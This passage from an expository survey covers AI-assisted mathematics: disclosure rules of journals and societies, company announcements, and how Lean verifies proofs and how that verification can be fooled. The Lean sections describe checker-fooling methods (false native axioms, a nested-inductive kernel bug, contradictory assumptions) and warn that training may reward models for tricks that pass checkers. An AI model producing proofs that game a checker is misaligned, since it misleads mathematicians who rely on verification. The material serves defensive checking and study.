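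Georgiev and colleagues expect others to be able to reproduce their results "with the information given and enough experiments", meaning that others could find equally good constructions, not necessarily the same programs. Their comparison of a strong language model with a cheap one identifies the models only by relative price, so an outsider could not repeat it exactly. Google Cloud now lets outside users run AlphaEvolve, but its *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes each experiment as a resource on the company's servers. Anyone who reruns an old experiment will use whatever version Google hosts at the time.

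Small networks are much easier to rerun. Wang and colleagues' networks have at most tens of thousands of weights, and training one to a residual of about 10⁻⁸ took around three hours on a single graphics processor. Retraining from a new seed gives different weights, so a reader should compare conclusions rather than weights. In the knot project, for example, the same three inputs should rank highest each time.

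A reader can check a certificate without the model that produced it, because the check needs only the object itself. The number 1.414 would pass the contraction test even if nobody could get the model to propose it again, and a reader can test the water-wave coefficients without training a network. Repeating a test of a model's ability, however, requires access to the model. The second batch of First Proof tested models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. Once the companies withdraw them, nobody will be able to repeat the test, and readers will have to rely on the answers, grades and costs that the organizers recorded.

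## What disclosure rules ask for, and what is disclosed in practice

Readers who cannot rerun a model depend on what its users recorded and chose to publish. Mathematicians usually publish the proof and leave out the failed attempts and the conversation that supplied the main idea. Since 2023, societies and journals have made rules for papers that use AI, though authors can satisfy most of them in a few sentences. Companies often announce results outside journals, and the rules do not cover those announcements.

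### Societies and journals

The American Mathematical Society approved its guidelines for computer-assisted proofs in January 2017, before language models could do serious mathematics. Under the guidelines, authors should give enough detail for experts to validate the proof, and independent researchers should be able to examine all the relevant calculations. The guidelines recommend complete descriptions of algorithms and access to the software, and suggest that source code may be important when authors wrote their own programs or used uncommon ones. They leave the choice of standards to each research community. They have little bearing on a language model's proof in ordinary prose if it involves no calculation.

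The American Mathematical Society has adopted a February 2023 statement on AI from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, and reproduces it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how. They are responsible for everything in the paper, and cannot list the tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The statement covers AI used for writing, for images, and for collecting or analysing data. It does not mention finding a proof, which matters more to mathematicians than any of these uses. A preprint, *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, argues that general rules for science apply to mathematics in many respects, but that mathematicians also need some of their own.

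The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires authors to declare any AI they used to generate ideas, perform calculations, construct or verify proofs, or improve the language. They must name the tool and describe its contribution, and the journal may ask for further details.

*Annals of Mathematics* has a shorter rule. Its *Submission Guidelines* require every manuscript to include an AI use declaration. If a tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. This is probably the most useful requirement for referees, because they learn which pages to read most carefully. The guidelines do not require authors to name the tool.

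The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) has the most detailed rule. It is summarized in *Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM)*, one of the summaries of publishers' policies kept by the software company BioRender, which checked it in May 2026. Authors who used AI only to polish their language need a simple acknowledgement. For anything more, they must give the tool and version, the exact method (such as the prompt), the content that AI changed or generated and, where possible, the code or data needed to reproduce the results. Serious misrepresentation can lead to rejection, limits on future submissions, a report to the author's institution, or retraction. The policy dates from October 2023, and its sample disclosure describes using "GPT-4" on a single day. It suits a system of many agents much less well than an author who types a question and copies the answer,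 because the agents often write one another's instructions.

ArXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers before refereeing, may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Examples include references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the suspension, arXiv will take the authors' papers only once a reputable refereed venue has accepted them, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) approved of the penalty but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The penalty also does not cover a case more troubling for mathematics, in which an author deletes the stray comment,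 corrects the references and posts a proof that nobody has understood.

Publishers also restrict how referees use AI. The London Mathematical Society treats uploading a manuscript to an AI tool for review as misconduct. It allows referees to use AI to improve the wording of a finished report if they declare it. SIAM also forbids referees from uploading manuscripts to AI tools, to protect confidentiality.

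### The Leiden Declaration

The publishing committee (CoP) of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of mathematical societies, lists only one document on AI in its *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*. This is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the IMU endorsed on 2 June 2026, the day it appeared. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, and a working group of 16, convened by the mathematician Jim Portegies, wrote it over the following eight months.

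Its first recommendation is that mathematicians include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, which should cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. The working group left the exact form open, expecting it to evolve. It pointed authors to the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

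Other recommendations are that human authors keep sole responsibility for the correctness of the results and for citing earlier work, and that credit go to humans. Because language models often reproduce ideas without citing their sources, authors should look for those sources and state in the paper when they cannot find them. This goes further than the journals' rules, which make authors responsible for citations but do not require them to disclose that an idea may have an unknown source.

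The declaration also urges mathematical organizations to demand publication in refereed journals, proceedings and books. A press release or blog post can support a paper but not replace it. For results from automated tools, organizations might require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission.

By autumn 2026 the declaration had 4,445 signatories. Besides the IMU, its endorsers included the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative, and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which called the recommendations "intentionally modest". There are no penalties for ignoring them. The working group acknowledged that mathematicians do not have the standing in corporate decisions that they have in academic policy. It asked that collaborations with industry meet at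 least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, but it cannot enforce this.

The table compares the rules. "Yes" means authors must supply the item, "advised" means the rule recommends it, and a dash means the rule does not specifically mention it.

| Rule | Model name | Version | Prompts | Code | Data | Weights | Hyperparameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society, computer-assisted proofs | – | – | – | Advised for unusual programs | – | – | – | – |
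| American Mathematical Society, AI | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* | Advised | – | – | Advised | Advised | – | – | Advised |
| London Mathematical Society | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Annals of Mathematics | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SIAM, as summarized by BioRender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where possible | Where possible | – | – | – |
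| ArXiv's penalty for unchecked output | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A list like this can miss useful requirements. The row for the *Annals* contains only dashes, yet the journal asks for something more useful to a referee than a version number. None of the rules mentions failed attempts. They also leave out weights and hyperparameters, but that omission is less serious because readers seldom need those details to check a proof.

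Some journals in neighbouring fields require more. The American Physical Society's new policy requires authors to state the tool's name and version, the kind of help it provided, and the instructions they gave it, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*.

### Disclosure stage by stage

Tian and Narayanan think that a phrase such as "the AI proved the theorem" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. They propose describing AI's part in each stage of the research separately. Each stage has one short scale, except verification, which has two because checking an argument is different from checking a computation.

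| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | F-0: people posed it. F-1: AI refined it enough to change the direction of the research. F-2: AI posed it, given only broad guidance. |
| Finding the solution | S-0: a prompt with little follow-up. S-1: a long exchange between people and AI. S-2: an automatic loop involving programs, tools or several agents. |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked it completely. A-1: the authors or their collaborators have. A-2: an independent expert has. A-3: a proof assistant has. |
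| Checking the computation | N-0: the proof needs none. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: a certificate that someone has independently reproduced or built into a formal proof. |
| Writing the paper | T-0: AI wrote it. T-1: the authors revised an AI draft. T-2: people wrote or substantially reorganized it. |

One of their examples is Tian's own paper on codes that spread data over several servers so that a failed server can be rebuilt from the others. Tian chose the problem (F-0) and guided GPT-6 Astra through a series of prompts (S-1). The model proposed the main argument, ran searches, and produced exact certificates, a program to verify them and a first draft. Tian then checked the reasoning (A-1), tested the program (N-2) and revised the draft (T-1). A referee can learn from these five disclosure codes, which take up less than a line, that no outsider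 has yet checked the argument.

A paper is only as reliable as its weakest essential part. If the reasoning is at A-0, the theorem remains provisional even when the computation is at N-3. A high level on the writing scale does not change this, because a well-written paper can still be wrong.

Tian and Narayanan oppose stating what percentage of a paper came from AI. The figure would depend on whether one counted words, hours, proof steps or original ideas, and some of these cannot be measured objectively. They prefer to identify which components came from AI. Even a short lemma deserves a prominent mention if it overcame the main obstacle.

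The scheme has no level for statement fidelity, as Tian and Narayanan acknowledge, so a Lean proof gets A-3 whether or not anyone has compared the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. It also doesn't record the number of attempts, the problems on which the model failed, or the cost. The S scale separates one prompt from a long conversation, but an author who sent the same prompt a thousand times and kept the best answer could still report S-0. The codes therefore summarize who did what and who checked it well, but they need a few numbers alongside them.

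### What authors disclose

Tian and Narayanan applied their scheme to 24 recent results in information theory, mostly from preprints. For 11 results, the authors disclosed too little to show how they had used AI to find the solution. For nine, readers could not tell who, if anyone, had checked the reasoning. Six results had both gaps. The sample is not random, and some classifications are judgement calls. But these gaps appeared even though the sample consists largely of papers whose authors had chosen to mention AI.

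Authors often wrote that they took responsibility for the paper, as the journals' rules require. Readers then know who is accountable for errors, but not whether anyone checked for them. Authors can disclose more with little extra effort, as Vincent Tan does in his two papers on communication channels. In each, he names the AI systems, lists what they helped with, and states that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof.

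Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) disclose much more in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*. They present five results about Banach spaces, a type of space that can have infinitely many dimensions, with proofs that came essentially from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and OpenAI's Codex agents. They name the mathematician who proposed each problem. They explain that no mathematician supplied the intermediate steps, that they checked and edited the proofs afterwards, and that the proofs have not been formally verified. The model's original outputs are on the project's website, so readers can compare them with the printed proofs. The paper also describes an automatic pipeline that collected open questions from published work and tried to answer them.

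### What companies disclose

In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found published solutions. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts the episode. Checking the solutions could not have exposed the mistake, which was about where they came from.

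In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom and other mathematicians verified the counterexample, and their paper gave readers good grounds to believe the mathematics. Readers had much less evidence for judging the model, because nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

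Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that its methods took more than a year to appear in a refereed journal. Some of that delay is normal, since refereeing in mathematics is slow. But authors usually post a preprint while they wait, and a company could describe its methods when it announces a result.

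Companies have since begun to publish some figures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives results from an internal version of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes, at roughly $2,000. This covers the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems", so readers cannot work out the cost of the whole project from it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times higher. He also complained that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

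Anthropic reported how many tokens and subagents it used to get its August 2026 result on the zeros of the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Subagents are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. Figures like these show how much computing a successful attempt took, but not how often similar attempts would fail.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles on problems from many branches of mathematics. Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, that OpenAI reported its models worked an average of three hours on each result. Many but not all of the articles came with Lean code. For example, Tian and Narayanan found Lean code for OpenAI's manuscript on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, but none for its full proof of a related conjecture. They also found no record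 that any person had completely checked that second proof.

An average of three hours is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running. A single agent would do three hours of work in that time, but as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations could do about 30,000 hours, at a much higher cost.

Every article in the October release lists "OpenAI" as its author. Friedman objects that mathematicians hardly ever treat a company as an author, and suspects that OpenAI kept its own mathematicians anonymous to show off the product. A more charitable reading is that naming a person would be misleading if nobody wrote or fully checked the article. But without a named person, a reader who finds a gap has nobody to ask, and no particular mathematician has staked a reputation on the proof. *Annals of Mathematics* requires human authors, so OpenAI could not submit the articles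 there in this form.

### The case for withholding

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their prompts and the software that coordinates their agents private, since these could help a competitor get the same results. Portegies told Scientific American that research on AI proofs is increasingly done in private because so much commercial interest is involved. According to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, OpenAI accompanied its ten August results with a statement on its "responsibility to the mathematical community", which acknowledged mathematicians' concerns about attribution and about who answers for the correctness of AI-assisted work.

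A more principled defence of secrecy also appeared in the replies to *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. Writing after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit called on mathematicians to adopt a version of the standards of experimental science. He proposed that anyone who gets a result with AI agents should explain in detail how they did it, including the agents, training data, prompts and dates. A reader named Andrew replied that mathematicians do not require this of one another, and that someone might think about a problem for years and then have the idea while taking out the bins. Andrew argued that a proof a computer can check is already easier to reproduce than most research, so there is no reason to ask for the inspiration to be reproducible too.

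Woit answered that mathematicians need to know how these tools produce results so that they can use the tools and decide how to respond to them, and that reproducibility was not the point. This seems right. Andrew's argument applies only to the theorem, but OpenAI also presented the proof as evidence of what its model could do, and it owes readers some support for that claim.

The Navier–Stokes case also shows how withholding details can lead to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with some help from AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged that it began its own work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge. Buckmaster said he was told that OpenAI's model had been given only the problem statement. A dated record of the prompts and training data would help to settle whether any of the earlier work reached the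 model. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the company's account or on rumours.

### Why authors keep quiet

Individual authors are tempted to leave out the AI's help because mathematicians may lose credit for admitting that it did anything important. Companies gain publicity from emphasizing what the AI did, so they are tempted to leave out human help instead.

*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the mathematics website of Washington University in St. Louis, describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They worry more that readers will think the ideas were not theirs than that readers will think the proof is wrong. The essay calls this a coordination problem. If everyone disclosed, a mention of AI would be as unremarkable as citing a software package, but the first authors to disclose take a risk that later ones will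 not.

Penalties do little to change this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an author believes that disclosing AI's role will raise the chance of rejection by 5 percentage points, and that a journal will discover one concealment in a thousand. An author who cares only about their own career will then disclose only if being caught is at least 50 times as bad as a rejection. Plenty of authors are honest regardless, but when detection is rare, a journal can achieve more by making disclosure safe than by making the punishment harsher.

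Detection of AI use is probably rare. In *Policies for Use of AI in Publications of the American Meteorological Society*, Anthony Broccoli, the society's publications commissioner, told a meeting that no reliable method can determine whether AI produced some or all of a manuscript. Detection may be especially hard in mathematics. Detection software looks for patterns in prose, and an author who takes the idea for a lemma from a model but writes it up alone leaves no such pattern.

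The best available figures come from medicine. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports a study of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to cancer journals in the first half of 2024. A detector flagged AI-generated text in 36 percent of the abstracts, but only 9 percent of authors disclosed using AI when the journals asked. If every flag was correct, at least three-quarters of the authors who used AI in their abstracts did not disclose it. The true share could be lower, since the detector may have flagged human writing. The study looked at the wording of abstracts, so it does not measure how often mathematicians hide AI's part in a proof, but it does show that authors may not answer fully when asked directly on a submission form.

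### Testing the remedies

*Annals of Mathematics* requires a declaration with every manuscript, whether or not the authors used AI. This should reduce the stigma of declaring AI use, because every manuscript has a declaration. It also makes concealment more serious, since an author who hides AI use has to make a false statement instead of merely leaving something out. Nair reports that in August 2025 COPE made undisclosed use of AI a ground for retraction. But the cancer journals also asked their authors about AI use, and most of those whom the detector flagged apparently disclosed nothing. A compulsory declaration is worth having, but an editor should not treat "none" as evidence that a paper involved no AI.

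*The Disclosure Tax* proposes separating routine help, such as typesetting or searching the literature, from help with the strategy of the proof. Authors could then acknowledge routine help in a plain sentence without seeming to give away credit for the ideas. SIAM already makes a similar distinction for polishing the language. The separation works for easy cases, but much of what mathematicians do with AI falls in between. Tan used models to help refine intermediate lemmas and look for gaps in arguments, which is more than typesetting, but it would be unfair to conclude that the models devised the proof. The *Annals* handles such cases better by having authors describe the contribution and say where it is, so they don't have to categorize it.

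A form with boxes to tick would take authors less effort. SPIE, a society that publishes optics journals, uses one. Authors indicate whether they used AI in categories such as code, data analysis and figures, and the society explicitly avoids "exhaustive technological disclosure". A similar form for mathematics would make papers easier to compare. But a ticked box would not have shown how much prompting the model needed for Gu and Sellke's counterexample about entropy, so the form would need at least a box for the number of attempts.

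Woit's proposal would answer that question, but most people could not comply with it in full. An academic who uses a closed model has no access to its training data. A complete log of ten thousand agents would be too long for anyone to read, although a computer could search it for signs of earlier work. A short account, with the log stored in an archive, would meet most of Woit's aims. The larger difficulty is getting AI companies to cooperate. One reader of the post wrote that mathematicians have no leverage over them, and that even a complete academic boycott would make little difference to the companies' income.

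The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, formed to advise OpenAI, went further in a statement that Woit quotes. It asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. This would let outsiders test a company's claims about its models while the models were still available. It would also delay or prevent the appearance of some correct theorems, and a company can see an advantage in announcing a famous result before its competitors. The group assumed that companies would continue such testing when it made its other recommendations, which include releasing details of how results were achieved.

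Fixing the list of problems in advance has worked better, at least for claims about what a model can do. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch of First Proof. It published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Readers could count the model's failures even though they could not use it themselves. A company can disclose results this way without revealing its prompts or weights, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to.

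### A model disclosure statement

The paper in the example below, its authors Reyes and Lind, and the model they used, Orrery, are all invented. Their statement covers what the *Annals*, the London Mathematical Society and SIAM require, and adds the attempts and failures, which their rules don't ask for.

> **Tool and computational resource disclosure.** We chose the problem ourselves and reduced Theorem 1.1 to Lemma 3.2 without AI. Orrery 4 (version of 3 August 2026, public website, default settings) then proposed the weighting used in Lemma 3.2, wrote the first proof of the lemma, and wrote the search program that found the coefficients in Appendix A. The other ideas in the paper are ours. We asked for a proof of Lemma 3.2 in 23 separate conversations, with prompts that included the reduction and two failed approaches. Nineteen produced wrong or incomplete arguments, three proved a special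 case, and one produced the proof that we adapted. We also tried and failed to prove Conjecture 6.1 in 40 conversations. All 63 conversations cost about $310. Reyes and Lind separately checked every step of Sections 2 to 5. A colleague who took no part in the work, named in the acknowledgements, read only Lemma 3.2 and its proof. Theorem 1.1 depends on the 412 exact fractions in Appendix A. Our checking program uses exact arithmetic and runs in four minutes on a laptop. Lind wrote a second program without AI and without consulting the first, and it gives the same result. Orrery translated Lemma 3.2 and its proof into Lean, and Reyes compared the formal statement, including its definitions, with the printed lemma. We have not formalized the deduction of Theorem 1.1 from the lemma. We wrote the paper ourselves and used Orrery to correct the English in Section 1. We searched for earlier uses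 of the weighting and found a similar one, which we cite in Section 3. We do not know whether Orrery's training data included it. The archived repository, version 1.0, contains all the prompts and conversations, the fractions, both checking programs, the search program, and the Lean files, with the Lean and Mathlib versions. We do not have access to Orrery's weights or training settings, and no step of the proof depends on them. We take full responsibility for the paper, including its citations.

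## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and how the check can fail

Authors and companies use "checked in Lean" to describe anything from a tick mark in an editor window to a five-hour run with six checking programs. How much readers can trust the claim depends on which checks somebody ran and who or what wrote the code.

### From source code to the kernel

The kernel checks a raw proof, not the file that an author types. A program called the elaborator translates the file into the raw proof, filling in everything the author left out. In the theorem `2 = 2`, for example, it determines that each 2 is a whole number rather than a real number, and it turns the command `rfl` into the raw proof `Eq.refl 2`. Lean users call commands like `rfl` tactics, and some tactics search the library or do a page of algebra. Tactics are ordinary programs and can have bugs, but the kernel still checks the raw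 proof they produce.

Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. Suppose the library contains two theorems:

- `add_two`: for every whole number n, if n is even, then n + 2 is even.
- `two_even`: 2 is even.

The raw proof that 4 is even is then `add_two 2 two_even`. The kernel substitutes 2 for n in `add_two`, which then requires a proof that 2 is even, and confirms that `two_even` has that type. This gives a proof that 2 + 2 is even. The theorem is about 4, so the kernel also has to compute 2 + 2. If the author had supplied a proof that 6 is even instead of `two_even`, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof, even though the theorem is true.

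The kernel also checks definitions. Many of them are inductive types, which list the ways to build an object. A whole number, for instance, is either 0 or the number after another whole number, and from that list the kernel generates the rule of proof by induction. Some inductive types refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees, so "tree" appears inside "list". These nested types need extra bookkeeping in the kernel, and a mistake in that bookkeeping caused the best-known Lean bug of 2026.

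Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that the theorem's proof depends on. A normal Lean proof uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one. If the proof or anything it relies on contains a `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`. An axiom the author added, such as Abramov's `2 = 3`, appears under its own name.

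Two further steps recheck the result. Lean stores its compiled output in files, which `leanchecker` (formerly `lean4checker`) can replay through the kernel. Another tool exports the raw proof as plain data that contains no Lean programs to run and that independent checkers can read. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* orders the checks by strictness, roughly as follows.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
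|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor, or a build with no errors or warnings | Gaps in the theorem's own proof; mistakes by tactics | A placeholder or false axiom in something the proof relies on |
| List of axioms | Placeholders and extra axioms anywhere behind the theorem | Code that adds theorems without sending them to the kernel |
| Replay of the compiled files | Theorems that the kernel never checked | Files or programs built to deceive the checker; kernel bugs |
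| Comparison with a trusted statement, and a recheck of the export by several kernels | An altered statement; malicious programs; a bug in only one of the checkers | A wrong trusted statement; a fault in the comparison tool or the isolation; bugs that let the same proof past every checker |

The list of axioms takes seconds to produce and can expose a fake proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes one that the security company Trail of Bits made from a bug in Lean. To save time, Lean can run a compiled program and adopt its answer as an axiom, so a reader has to trust the compiler too. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, Ilunga's team found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text. For a position extremely far along the text, the definition gave an empty piece, but the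 compiled program gave the whole text. The team used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed its blue ticks beside the result.

The kernel had worked correctly, since any statement follows from a false axiom. The trick was visible in the list of axioms, which had a fourth entry with "native" in its name. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

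### Code that nobody has read

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It tells readers to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whether or not the model intends anything. A colleague who gets stuck will usually leave a `sorry` and mention it. But if a company rewards a model during training whenever a checker accepts its output, the training may favour both real proofs and tricks that fool the checker. A reviewer reading through millions of lines is unlikely to find such a trick.

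In a discussion on Lean's chat forum, Rute (2025) described a simple trick, which is to place contradictory assumptions above a theorem so that anything follows from them. Rute added that such cases had been rare. A year later, in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) still had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The case for strict handling therefore rests more on what models could do than on what they have done. The precautions are still worthwhile because they take a few hours of computing, while a false proof of a famous theorem could mislead people for much longer.

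Compiling a Lean file is risky because the file can contain programs that run during compilation. These programs can delete a reader's files or tamper with the checker, and if an attack on the computer succeeds, later checks on that machine can't be trusted. A reader should therefore compile unreviewed code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access.

Searching the source files for `sorry` and for declared axioms is a sensible first step. Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses is more reliable, because a program inside the code can create an axiom without the usual keyword. Neither check shows that the theorem is the one the reader cares about. A file could redefine a familiar symbol so that the code appears to state a famous theorem but Lean proves something trivial.

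Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, deals with altered statements. The person doing the checking writes a short file called the challenge, which contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The code under test is the solution. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the raw proof. Then, outside the sandbox, it checks that:

1. the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use;
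2. the proof uses only permitted axioms;
3. every kernel that the user has chosen accepts the proof.

The `--paranoid` option uses several separately written kernels. Someone still has to check that the challenge has the right meaning, because Comparator would accept a solution that matches a badly worded challenge.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned this advice into a test that mathematicians could apply to any announcement. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on 12 November, Buzzard suggests asking four questions about a collection of Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it:

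1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Only a person who understands the mathematics can answer the first question, which the next section covers. Computers can do most of the checking for the other three. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Buzzard names Comparator and its paranoid mode as the tools for the last two.

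A reviewer may not have the hardware to compile a large formal proof. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof was 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

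Few referees have such a machine. The only practical way for Buzzard to answer the question was to borrow one from the company whose work he was checking, which is not ideal even if there is no reason to suspect anything. An exported proof makes independent checking easier, because other people with large computers can recheck the same file and compare results.

A successful compilation means that Lean accepted everything in the code, but not that the code contains the advertised theorem. Someone can check that separately with a challenge file, even if the code is too long to read. Buzzard points out that many of the Lean files in OpenAI's October release had not yet gone through these tests. He had no reason to expect failures, but until someone runs the tests, readers have only the company's word that the code passes.

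### The bugs of 2026

Before 2026, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the increase since then to AI models that had become very good at finding them. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator because Comparator rechecks the exported proof separately.

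The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that the procedure always leads to 1, whatever the starting number, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof, written in Lean with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

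de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from `False`, so the "disproof" gave no information about the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A type can carry extra information, called a parameter, which its objects may not use. To process a nested type, the kernel translates it into a simpler form. This translation removed unused parameters before the kernel had checked them, so the kernel did not detect invalid ones. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

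An author writing ordinary Lean could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the elaborator would have caught the bad parameter. Exploiting the bug took a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The bug is therefore little reason to doubt older proofs written in good faith, and anyone worried can recheck them with the repaired kernel.

Some people suggested restricting programs of this kind. De Moura considers that misguided, because an attacker could bypass the elaborator by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

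The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda inspected the parameter that the kernel skipped, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, which made it accept certain faulty expressions. The disproof put one of those expressions in that parameter, so it passed both checkers.

About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available. Comparator offered no protection by itself, because the kernel it ran had the same fault. The release note in the Lean Language Reference therefore urged people who check untrusted proofs to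 update nanoda as well as Lean.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found more programming mistakes, which the developers fixed. On 24 August de Moura published another postmortem, on a wider search for soundness bugs. Breitner describes a short spike of discoveries that also affected other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a longer history of such bugs, several in the part of its kernel that handles recursive functions.

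*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. A wrong statement seems more likely to win the bet, because better checkers do nothing to prevent one.

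### Whether independent checkers help

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz episode shows a mistake in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and HOL Light construct inductive types outside the kernel from a few simple principles, so a programming mistake in the construction makes the proof fail but does not introduce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, where the same kind of mistake can make false theorems provable. Paulson admits that the constructions are very tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

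Paulson is also sceptical about independent checkers. They require the proof assistant to keep the whole raw proof, which takes a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down.

The first argument is good, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel. The second looks weaker given what de Moura published two days later. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before Kumar published the disproof, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. Nanoda also worked as a backup by catching every mistake Selsam found, although those mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from false proofs published in earnest.

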